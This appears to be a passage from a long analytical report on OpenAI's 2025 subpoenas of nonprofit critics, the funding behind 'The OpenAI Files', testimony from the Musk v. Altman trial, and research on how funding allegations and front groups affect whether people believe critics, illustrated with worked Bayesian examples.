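Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reader starts with a 2 percent probability that Musk secretly backed Encode. Suppose also that the chance of his paying for research on Altman is 60 percent if he backed Encode and 40 percent if he did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives:

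(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) ≈ 0.03

The reader's suspicion rises from 2 percent to 3 percent. A bank record of a hidden payment from Musk to Encode would raise it far more, because such a record would almost never exist unless he had backed the group. If the record were 500 times as likely to turn up with his backing as without it, the suspicion would rise from 2 percent to about 91 percent.

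Using a group as a front also takes more cooperation than hiring an investigator, who sells a service to whoever pays. To use Encode this way, Musk would have needed its leaders to accept his money and instructions, deny both in public, and have their lawyers mislead OpenAI's lawyers. More than fifty groups belonged to the coalition that petitioned Bonta in 2025, so even proof that Musk had secretly paid one of them would be weak evidence about the rest.

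The dossiers would be better evidence against a nonprofit if the same people or money were involved in both, for instance if one of Musk's intermediaries had also advised Encode. No published account reports such an overlap. Similarly, OpenAI's role in one coalition is a good reason to ask other supporters of age checks who funds them, but most may have no connection with the company.

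## The OpenAI Files and whether a critic's backer affects the truth of a claim

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025, two months before OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project to find out who was funding its work. The Midas Project's known funders include investors in one of OpenAI's rivals. How much that matters depends on the claim, because some of the report's claims rest on OpenAI's own documents and others on unnamed sources. In 2026, witnesses in Musk's lawsuit testified about several of the claims.

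### Four subjects and more than 200 sources

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent roughly a month on the report, according to Field, in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. It covers four subjects:

- the restructuring, especially the end of limits on investors' returns and the powers the nonprofit would keep
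- Sam Altman's integrity, including accounts that he misled his board
- transparency and safety, including rushed safety tests and exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company
- conflicts of interest, through investments that Altman and the nonprofit's directors held in companies doing business with OpenAI

The publishers drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and news articles. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the press release for the launch, puts the number of sources at over 200, including accounts by dozens of former employees. Much of the material was already public, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. The two groups collected it and added some charts and a set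 of demands, including that OpenAI keep its profit caps and vet its leaders for conflicts of interest.

Johnston told Field that it was an "archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions, but the publishers had clearly taken a position. On the site, they described the restructuring as the "final unmasking" of the company. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said in the press release that Altman had lied repeatedly to board members and "engaged in self-dealing". OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

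### Grants from two investors in Anthropic

The groups wrote on the site that they had "complete editorial independence" and had received no money, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. Nobody has produced evidence that this is false. But the statement covers only competitors, and each group had a funder that had invested in Anthropic.

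The Tech Oversight Project says on its website that all its funding comes from philanthropic organisations, such as Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action. Omidyar Network lists a $150,000 grant to the project in December 2023. The following April, Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought Anthropic shares from FTX's bankrupt estate. It said it hoped investors like itself would protect Anthropic's mission after "the governance failures at OpenAI". The shares cost $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Pierre Omidyar, the network's founder, was one of the people OpenAI suspected of secretly funding another critic, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

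Economic Security Project Action has no known stake in a developer, but a sister organisation, Economic Security California, belongs to the coalition that petitioned Rob Bonta to stop the restructuring.

The Midas Project's best-documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a $31,000 grant from him to the group. Twelve evaluators advise Tallinn on these grants, though he can adjust the final amounts. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, the Midas Project said this was its biggest institutional grant so far and that most of its money had come from individuals, whom it did not name. The group does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which may be incomplete.

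The fund's lists also partly answer Jason Kwon's question about who funds Encode. They show recommended grants from Tallinn of $50,000 in 2024, when the group was called Encode Justice, and $516,000 in 2025. These grants link Encode to an Anthropic investor more directly than the reported grant from the Future of Life Institute does, and they are large for a group with three full-time employees. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, is listed in both years too, with $278,000 in 2024 and $150,000 in 2025.

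Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, had asked whether her client's critics had backers with shares in a competitor. Each publisher of *The OpenAI Files* had at least one funder that had invested in Anthropic. Their support counts as disclosed funding, and it came from investors with small or early stakes in Anthropic, not from the company. There is no sign that either investor chose what went into the report. Still, a reader who sees Anthropic's name in a statement of independence would reasonably want to know about these investments, and the publishers could have added a sentence mentioning them.

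### What the trial did to the report's claims

Readers can check the claim about profit caps without trusting Johnston or his donors. The publishers put two of OpenAI's own announcements side by side on the report's homepage. In 2019 the company wrote that its structure put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a corporation that would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI never denied that the caps would go. Fortune (2026) reported that the $6.6 billion OpenAI had raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it restructured without the caps. This supports the report's claim that investors had made their money conditional on the change.

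The publishers also predicted that the nonprofit would lose the authority to hold the company to its mission. The final terms of October 2025 partly superseded that prediction by putting the mission first in decisions about safety and security. The critics at Not For Private Gain welcomed this but regretted that the requirement did not explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying. The publishers' claim that OpenAI was trading away its "legal obligation to humanity" is too strong for the deal OpenAI eventually made. The trial did not settle how much power the nonprofit really has.

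The trial added much more support to the claim that Altman had misled colleagues. In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, said publicly that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *The OpenAI Files* added quotations in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder, both doubted that Altman should lead the company to AGI. The quotations came from an Atlantic article about what the two had said in private in 2023, so readers were relying on a journalist and her sources, even though the quotations look like named testimony.

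In May 2026 both of them testified under oath. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go before its deployment safety board. The OpenAI Files contain nearly the same story as an example of Altman lying to board members. Murati was an executive, so her account supports the substance of the story but seems to correct who was misled. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

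Sutskever confirmed that he spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal within days of it, but he has not said the evidence was wrong.

OpenAI's main answer to the charges about the dismissal is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by Fortune (2024), the lawyers found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board but concluded that his conduct did not require the board to remove him. OpenAI published only the summary. These findings are compatible with much of what Murati and Sutskever described. Altman also attacked Musk's motives, testifying that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his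 death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The evidence on conflicts of interest is mixed. The publishers offered what Field called their "best guess" at Altman's investments, including companies such as Helion, a nuclear fusion startup, that were doing business with OpenAI or discussing it. It emerged at the trial that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited this in a letter to Altman four days after the news broke. The letter also cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised the startup's value more than sixfold. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion.

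This makes the publishers' general worry look reasonable, but it does not prove Haworth's charge of self-dealing, which would require evidence that Altman improperly used his position at OpenAI to benefit himself. The committee was asking for documents and had made no finding. It noted that OpenAI's board had reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, although the company had not disclosed details.

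Several of the harshest claims come from anonymous sources. For example, in a December 2023 Washington Post article, unnamed senior employees described Altman as psychologically abusive and said he created chaos. Murati has since testified that he created chaos. (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she blamed Musk for it, which is probably a mistake, since she joined OpenAI after he had left.) Press accounts of her testimony do not mention abuse, so that claim still relies on anonymous sources.

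The publishers also repeated a claim that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation also reported that partners at the firm had tried to push him out, but Altman maintains that he was never fired, according to Tech Brew. Musk's lawyers brought up older criticism of Altman's career in cross-examination, but a lawyer's questions are not evidence.

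The trial could do little to test the claims about safety culture because the judge had excluded nearly all evidence on AI safety, but The New Yorker reported some. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, but the magazine reported that the team received 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

None of the press accounts describes trial evidence that flatly contradicted a central claim in the report. That is a decent result for two small advocacy groups, though the jury never ruled on any of these claims. Before the trial ended, the coalition that had petitioned Bonta drew a stronger conclusion from the testimony. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it told him that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they stood to gain, and asked him to revisit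 the deal. It quoted the trial evidence to support a position it had already held for a year.

### When a speaker's interests count

A circumstantial ad hominem rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, usually because the speaker would gain if people believed it. "An investor in Anthropic funded the Midas Project, so OpenAI did not lift its profit caps" is an obvious fallacy, because the project's funding has no bearing on whether OpenAI lifted the caps, which it did.

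It is sensible to say, "An investor in Anthropic funded the Midas Project, so I will check its summary of that Atlantic article before I repeat it." The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), objected to the textbook habit of treating every argument of this kind as a fallacy. He called an attack on someone's interests the "bias" type and reserved "circumstantial" for a clash between what people say and what they do, such as a smoker telling others to quit. He thought that showing a speaker is biased can justify giving the speaker's word less credit. Such an argument goes wrong when there is no good evidence of bias, when the bias is irrelevant to the point at issue, or when the attacker treats it as a refutation and stops listening.

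Whether a critic's backer matters depends largely on whether the critic is offering an argument or testimony. An argument gives people reasons they can check for themselves. Encode's brief on what Delaware law requires of directors, for example, is right or wrong according to the statute, regardless of Tallinn's money. A speaker giving testimony asks people to believe something because the speaker says so, which makes the speaker's honesty, knowledge and interests part of the evidence.

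The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), one of the fiercest critics of OpenAI's subpoenas, was one of three evaluators in the section of Tallinn's fund that recommended nearly all of Encode's 2025 grant. Readers could check his transcription of OpenAI's requests against the original that Kwon had published. His overstated claim that a judge had "admonished" the company was harder to check. His tie to Encode does not show that he exaggerated on purpose, but it would have given readers who knew about it a reason to look for the ruling.

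Courts routinely consider witnesses' interests when judging their credibility. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed that neither side had presented a decisive document, and quoted Judge Gonzalez Rogers telling the courtroom that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". When Musk and Altman remembered an old conversation differently, it was fair for OpenAI to point out that Musk owned a competitor and for Musk's lawyers to point out what Altman stood to lose.

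The other witnesses had mixed interests. Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, so they had some reason to want it damaged. But Sutskever also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion (Calcalist, *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*), which gave him a strong reason to want it to prosper. He had also started collecting his evidence well before he had a company to promote. The interest he acquired in 2024 cannot explain what he wrote in 2023, though it might affect how he describes it now.

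### Putting numbers on a backed accusation

The psychologists Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen proposed a way to work out how much facts such as a hidden backer should lower a listener's confidence in a claim. Their paper, *Because Hitler did it!* (2012), studied arguments of the form "Hitler supported that policy, so it must be bad". Such an argument has some force if Hitler was more likely to support bad policies than good ones, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. In three experiments, people found the argument about as convincing as the rule prescribed.

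The same approach works for a critic with a backer. In the invented example from earlier, Lantern is a nonprofit, Norwood is an AI developer and Halden is Norwood's competitor. Lantern now accuses Norwood of releasing a model without a promised safety test. The calculation uses three terms:

- The *prior* is the probability that the charge is true before anyone hears from Lantern. Suppose it is 30 percent.
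- A *likelihood* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence, such as Lantern's accusation, on the assumption that the charge is true, or on the assumption that it is false.
- The *posterior* is the probability that the charge is true once the evidence is in.

If Lantern is independent, suppose it would make the accusation with probability 0.6 if the charge is true and 0.1 if it is false. It sometimes misses real misconduct and occasionally gets things wrong. The posterior is:

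(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72 percent

If Halden is secretly backing Lantern, suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Lantern now catches more real misconduct, because it has more money and motivation, but it also makes far more false accusations:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39 percent

So the backing matters a great deal, but the accusation still raises the listener's estimate from 30 percent to 39. If Lantern would accuse Norwood no matter what, its accusation would be no evidence either way, and the estimate would stay at 30. The estimate would fall below 30 only if Lantern were more likely to accuse an innocent Norwood than a guilty one, and money from a rival is no reason to expect that. Proof that a critic is a front can therefore be a reason to disregard the critic's testimony, but it is not evidence that the company behaved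 well.

Usually the listener does not know whether there is a backer. Suppose the chance is 20 percent, and that it does not depend on whether the charge is true. The likelihoods are then weighted averages of the earlier ones, 0.66 if the charge is true and 0.20 if it is false:

(0.3 × 0.66) ÷ (0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.20) ≈ 59 percent

Backed critics make accusations more often, so hearing one raises the chance of Halden's paying the critic from 20 percent to about 41 percent. Averaging 72 and 39 using the original 20 percent chance gives 65 percent, which is too high.

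An unproven suspicion lowers Lantern's credibility by 13 points here, so it matters whether 20 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance of backing. A listener who put that chance at 3 percent would end up at 69 percent, hardly lower than if Lantern were certainly independent. Someone who suggests that a critic has a hidden backer is in effect asking listeners to raise their estimate, and should have evidence for it.

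Now suppose Lantern produces an internal Norwood email about skipping the test, and experts confirm that it is genuine. Suppose such an email is 20 times likelier to exist if the charge is true. It is easiest to work with odds. The prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, and multiplying the first figure by 20 gives 6 to 0.7:

6 ÷ (6 + 0.7) ≈ 90 percent

The calculated figure would be the same whoever supplied the email, even if Halden had paid for it, as long as the experts' confirmation does not rely on Lantern's word.

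| What the listener has | Probability that the charge is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| An accusation from an independent critic | 72% |
| An accusation from a critic backed by a rival | 39% |
| An accusation from a critic with a 20% chance of backing | 59% |
| A genuine document, 20 times likelier if the charge is true | 90% |

These figures are made up, and nobody knows the right ones for a real critic, but they show which facts matter. If the Midas Project had taken money from Musk, its statement of independence would be false, and Haworth's and Johnston's own characterisations of OpenAI would deserve less trust. Murati's sworn account of the safety review would be as reliable as before, because she gave it herself, and the 2019 and 2024 announcements would be too.

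### Choosing which true documents people see

A backer can still mislead people with genuine documents by choosing which ones to release. Suppose any given batch of Norwood's files has a 20 percent chance of containing an email like this one if the charge is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false, which is the same ratio of 20 to 1. If an auditor picks one batch at random and finds such an email, the listener should be 90 percent confident that the charge is true.

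But suppose Halden's investigators search 50 batches and hand Lantern the worst thing they find. They are almost certain to find an email like that if the charge is true, but they still have about a 39 percent chance if it is false, because innocent companies also produce emails that look bad out of context (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, treating the batches as independent). The ratio drops from 20 to about 2.5. Although the email is just as genuine as before, a listener who knows only that the search turned something up should now think the charge is 52 percent likely to be true.

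The remedy is to find out how wide the search was and what else was in the files. The length of the search also matters little if the document is so specific that an innocent company would almost never have produced it. Knowing who the backer is helps only indirectly, by warning people that someone may have searched hard. Independent critics also select their evidence. Johnston set out to collect evidence of broken promises, and nobody would expect him to give equal space to promises OpenAI had kept.

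Murati's case is a small example of the effect. On the report's homepage, the publishers quote her discomfort with Altman leading the company to AGI but do not mention that she backed his return in November 2023. The quotation supports their case, but someone who read only the homepage might assume that she had wanted him gone. At the trial, Murati testified that Altman had misled her, but also that she had supported his return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

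OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review has the same weakness, because OpenAI hired the lawyers and decided how much of their work to publish. The lawyers read 30,000 documents, far more than Johnston had, but unlike the 2019 and 2024 announcements, those documents are not open to outsiders to check.

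## How suspicion silences critics and lowers belief in their claims

The calculation about Lantern and Halden showed how much a careful listener should discount the claims of a critic who may have a hidden backer. Real listeners may discount them more, or not at all. Some critics never reach an audience because of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech because they fear the cost or the consequences. This needs separate evidence from disbelief, since critics may go quiet even when everyone trusts them, or keep talking when nobody listens.

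### What the subpoenas cost

Most of the evidence about silencing comes from the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, mainly from what their staff told reporters. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that the groups faced large legal bills whichever way they responded. Complying meant long searches and detailed answers, and asking a judge to cancel the subpoena would cost about as much.

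A written objection is much cheaper, but a group has to know that it can object. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project learned only after finding a lawyer and talking to other recipients that lawyers thought the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Encode had free lawyers. For the Midas Project, a $20,000 bill would have used up more than a quarter of its 2024 income.

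Even with volunteer lawyers, somebody who knows the group's files has to find the relevant emails and remember who said what to whom. Neither group has published how many hours it spent, but Johnston is the Midas Project's only employee, so nobody there was monitoring AI companies in any week he spent on the subpoena.

The insurance problem may last longer. After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy cover for legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston blamed the news coverage. (The headline exaggerates, since the visitor to Johnston's house was a process server with legal papers.) Johnston said that making an organisation uninsurable was another way to constrain its speech.

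This is Johnston's own account, and insurers are always wary of people who apply after the trouble has started. It is still plausible, because an insurer only has to estimate the chance of an expensive legal fight. A tiny group that has already drawn the attention of a very rich company's lawyers is a bad risk, even if the company is wrong to suspect, as OpenAI did, that Musk funded the Midas Project. Nobody has shown that OpenAI expected this to happen. But one libel suit could shut down a watchdog without insurance, so it may tone down or drop a claim that it believes to be true.

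Recipients therefore have an awkward choice about going public, which can bring sympathy and perhaps free lawyers but also lets every insurer know about the dispute.

### Former employees and other sources

If the Midas Project had handed over everything it had on OpenAI's restructuring, it would have revealed which former employees had talked to it and, as Johnston said in an interview quoted by Landymore, "what we said to them".

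Before the subpoenas, a former employee deciding whether to talk to a watchdog had to trust it to be discreet. Now that person also has to judge whether the watchdog could afford to resist a demand for its notes. No source is known to have lost anonymity this way, but that may not reassure the next one, who has to decide before knowing how a dispute will end.

Some of these people will go instead to a newspaper, which has its own lawyers and often some legal protection for its sources. The public may still get the information that way, but the watchdog groups would lose it, along with the chance to check their claims with people who had worked at the company.

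Fear also depends on temperament. Johnston found it "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his home address. Calvin was so surprised by the deputy at his door that he gave him a fist bump and wished him a good night.

### Attention

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" and complained that people were getting "a story about the subpoenas instead of a story of what's really at stake". Her foundation wanted to talk about who would control the charity's assets and how much of the new company the nonprofit would receive.

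The timing partly supports her complaint. The press first reported the subpoenas in September 2025 and covered them most in October, and the attorneys general approved the restructuring at the end of that month. Those were the last weeks in which public pressure could have changed the terms. But many readers who would have skipped an article on charity law probably learned about the restructuring from the subpoena story, and Field's own report explained Bell's objections to the deal. Nobody seems to have measured whether the subpoenas reduced or increased coverage of the restructuring.

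In the clearest documented case of delayed speech, Calvin kept quiet about most of Encode's subpoena until the governor had signed SB 53. He did so for tactical reasons and spoke at length afterwards.

### The critics who carried on

At least five of the seven groups continued their work on AI companies afterwards. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity backed a ballot measure in December 2025 that could have undone OpenAI's restructuring. Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that OpenAI's nonprofit and its business were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The Future of Life Institute published another set of safety grades in July 2026, and Encode's founder was on the panel that awarded them. Johnston kept criticising the industry in interviews.

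The coalition that had petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, now called EyesOnOpenAI, grew from more than fifty organisations to more than sixty by that January. In May 2026 it wrote to him again. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and asked Bonta to check whether the nonprofit's board was protected against conflicts of interest. It cited text messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives as reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

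Those messages had come out at Musk's trial. A year earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had responded to the coalition's first petition by noting how closely it echoed the company's competitors. The coalition still built its next letter on evidence from Musk's lawsuit, so the remark probably had not made it nervous about seeming to side with him.

The subpoenas also troubled people on friendlier terms with OpenAI. Robert Ross, a former foundation head who had served on an advisory commission that the company convened, called them "distressing" and worried about what they signalled to other nonprofits.

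### Counting the people who never spoke

These examples show that the subpoenas did not stop organised criticism. They cannot show how much criticism is missing.

The count of seven includes only nonprofits that said publicly that they had received a subpoena. If an eighth received one and quietly dropped the subject, it would appear in neither the count nor the news coverage. The seven are therefore a biased sample for judging whether recipients kept speaking out.

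Growth in a coalition has the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coalition of 50 groups would have grown to 80 without any subpoenas, but a company's subpoenas scared off 15 of the 30 newcomers. The coalition would still grow by 30 percent, to 65 groups. Observers might conclude that the subpoenas had backfired, even though they had kept away half the groups that would have joined.

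Researchers can sometimes measure a chilling effect if the behaviour leaves a record before and after the threat, as web searches do, and if they can compare the people affected with similar people who were not. The OpenAI case is badly suited to this because seven groups are too few and OpenAI chose groups that were already outspoken. Criticism of the restructuring would also have declined after October 2025 anyway, because the restructuring was finished. Anonymous surveys of nonprofit staff and former employees would help, although people can't always explain why they didn't do something. Studies of lawsuits against critics have a similar problem, because court files leave out anyone who kept quiet to avoid being sued.

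Grants from OpenAI's nonprofit further complicate the comparison. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant came with no special limits on advocacy, and that PICO would stay in the coalition and keep urging OpenAI's nonprofit to give away more. There is no sign that the grant changed PICO's position. But if some of the other recipients became quieter in 2026, an outsider could not easily tell whether they feared a subpoena, hoped for another grant or had turned to other work.

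No published study appears to have measured how many critics of AI companies have stopped speaking out, so any estimate of the total effect would be a guess. The direct harm to known groups is fairly well documented. Alexander Oldham, who withdrew two ballot measures after OpenAI reported him to a state agency, is the only person in these cases known to have given up and blamed the company.

### A conflict of interest against a flaw in the evidence

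Some of the coalition's members thought the subpoenas could also damage their credibility by implying ties to Musk. No experiment seems to have tested this effect for AI critics, but psychologists have studied how similar allegations affect belief in claims about other subjects.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence. The participants, 439 college students in one experiment and 199 American adults in another, each read 24 short scientific claims. Half of the claims were included only to disguise the purpose of the study. The other half were about unfamiliar or invented findings, so that nobody would have a firm opinion beforehand. One example was the claim that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

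Six of these claims appeared alone. Each of the other six came with one extra sentence, such as "the study had no control group" or "the scientist has been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for over eight years" (both paraphrased here). Participants rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The psychologists calculated how far each extra sentence moved ratings from the average for the same claim alone.

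| Content of the extra sentence | Students: change in points (effect size) | Adults: change in points (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | −0.63 (0.44) | −0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 (0.41) | −0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist made up data in this study | −0.70 (0.51) | −0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | −0.79 (0.58) | −0.93 (0.65) |
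| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.06) |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.08) |

A minus sign means less belief. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers varied. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

The conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the study or outright fraud did, since the differences among the top four rows were too small to be statistically reliable. Doubts about the scientist's competence had almost no effect. So people seem to mind possible dishonesty in a scientist far more than possible carelessness, although carelessness also produces false results.

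A company that cannot find a mistake in a critic's careful report may therefore do just as well by questioning who paid for it. But the experiment made funding unusually prominent, since participants read only a sentence or two about each claim and had no documents to check. Some may also not have understood why a missing control group matters, which would make attacks on evidence look weaker than they are. Barnes and colleagues thought most people would have understood, because the sentence called it a flaw.

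Some of the drop was also sensible, because a paid consultant's word deserves less trust than an independent scientist's. The experiment had no correct answer to compare responses with, so it could not show whether people had overreacted. In a later blog post, Barnes and his co-authors asked other researchers to look for the same effect with different materials and methods.

### Doctors and the funders of medical trials

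Experiments with doctors have produced mixed results. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* summarises one that Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. They gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. Each doctor read three.

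The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but among trials of equal quality, they found those funded by drug companies less credible and were less willing to act on them. Their distrust could be reasonable if drug companies hide unfavourable results more often than other funders do, since a reader cannot see this in a summary. How much distrust this would justify is unclear.

Two later experiments found no such effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues had 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 real summaries of trials funded by drug companies. They randomly assigned each doctor a version that didn't mention money, one that named the funder, or one that named the funder and gave the researchers' conflicts of interest. Doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Compared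 with the version that didn't mention money, average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the conflicts were also given. Both differences could easily have been chance. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results don't rule out a drop of about one point.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. On a ten-point scale, the trial's credibility averaged 4.64 when the summary named a company as the funder and 4.76 when it did not, which is no real difference. The psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply this opinion to the trial they were rating. They did find the trial 0.81 points less credible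 when the new drug did well than when it did not, perhaps because they knew that journals publish too many successes.

The results may differ partly because people received the information in different ways. Kesselheim's doctors read three summaries with different funders, which made the funder easier to notice. The students and adults in the Barnes experiments read the accusation right after the claim. The French and Dutch doctors each saw one summary with the funding in a note near the end, and many may have already assumed that a company had paid for the drug trial.

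If that explanation is right, a nonprofit that lists its donors on its website is unlikely to lose much trust, because the list resembles the note at the end of a summary. An executive's public suggestion that Musk may be behind the group is closer to the extra sentence in the Barnes experiments. The suggestion would also surprise people more than a drug company's name on a drug trial, since few assume that a small safety charity works for a billionaire.

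### Exposed fronts and the groups around them

Experiments on exposed fronts have found larger losses of trust. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports a four-week study of 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest. The study used three real groups with corporate sponsors, including the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. The students first gave their opinions. Two weeks later they read a press release from one of the groups, and a week after that they read a news-style article that revealed the group's sponsor and aims.

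The press release raised the front groups' average credibility from 4.78 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale and lowered support for the regulations they opposed from 5.57 to 5.31. After the exposure, the groups' credibility dropped to 4.18, well below where it had started, and the students largely stopped believing their argument, with support for regulation recovering to 5.52. The sponsor's credibility also fell, from 5.15 at the start to 4.63.

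Pfau and colleagues warned that students' political opinions are less stable than older people's, and that the experiment made them pay closer attention to the messages than they would have at home. There was also no comparison group that didn't read the exposure. The drop was too large and consistent for this to matter much, but it may be larger than a single news article would cause.

The damage can spread to groups that have done nothing wrong. *Poisoning the Well*, a paper by sociologists, describes two experiments. In one, people learned that a local advocacy group was secretly a front for a corporation, and in the other, that it was a front for a think tank. Trust in advocacy groups in general fell significantly in both.

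This gives honest nonprofits a reason to care about any front in their field. When the press revealed that OpenAI was behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, the resulting distrust may have spread to child-safety groups that had never heard of it. A company that wrongly accuses several nonprofits of being fronts could cause similar harm by making the public think such deception is normal. This last claim is an inference, because people in these experiments learned about a front that was real or presented as real, and none of them heard an unproven accusation and a denial.

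Warning people in advance has had inconsistent results. In the Pfau experiment, 116 of the students read a general message about misleading groups two weeks before the exposure. The message slightly protected their opinions on the regulations but did not change their view of the front groups. *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth* reports that a later experiment by Robertson and colleagues found no protection.

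### From foot powder to OpenAI

The adults in the second Barnes experiment responded much as the students had, so the results do not depend entirely on students. Those adults are a reasonable stand-in for voters reading a headline about AI. Attorneys general, legislators and specialist reporters have more time and more documents, so the doctors may be a better guide to how they would respond, but the evidence on doctors is divided.

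Researchers have shown over many trials that drug companies' studies report favourable results more often than other studies do, but nobody has a comparable record of accusations against AI companies, sorted by whether a rival had paid the accuser. People who discount a critic with a rival's backing may be right to do so, but they have less evidence to support that judgment than a doctor who discounts a company's drug trial.

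The greatest difference is that the experimenters stated the conflict or the hidden sponsor as a fact, while OpenAI mostly raised questions and described suspicions, which the nonprofits publicly denied. A denial and a lack of evidence should both reduce the effect, but readers may remember Musk's name and forget that his involvement was only raised as a question. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read the messages, so they cannot show how long the doubt lasts.

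The suspicion therefore probably made some of OpenAI's critics somewhat less credible to the general public. Estimating the effect in percentage points would require an experiment that shows people the actual accusation and denial.

### Asking first, and asking less

The cheapest way to avoid the legal costs is to ask critics directly about their funding. Johnston wrote that his group would have been "happy to tell you if you asked a single time". A letter asking whether Musk had given the Midas Project any money would have taken Johnston minutes to answer and given insurers no reason to worry.

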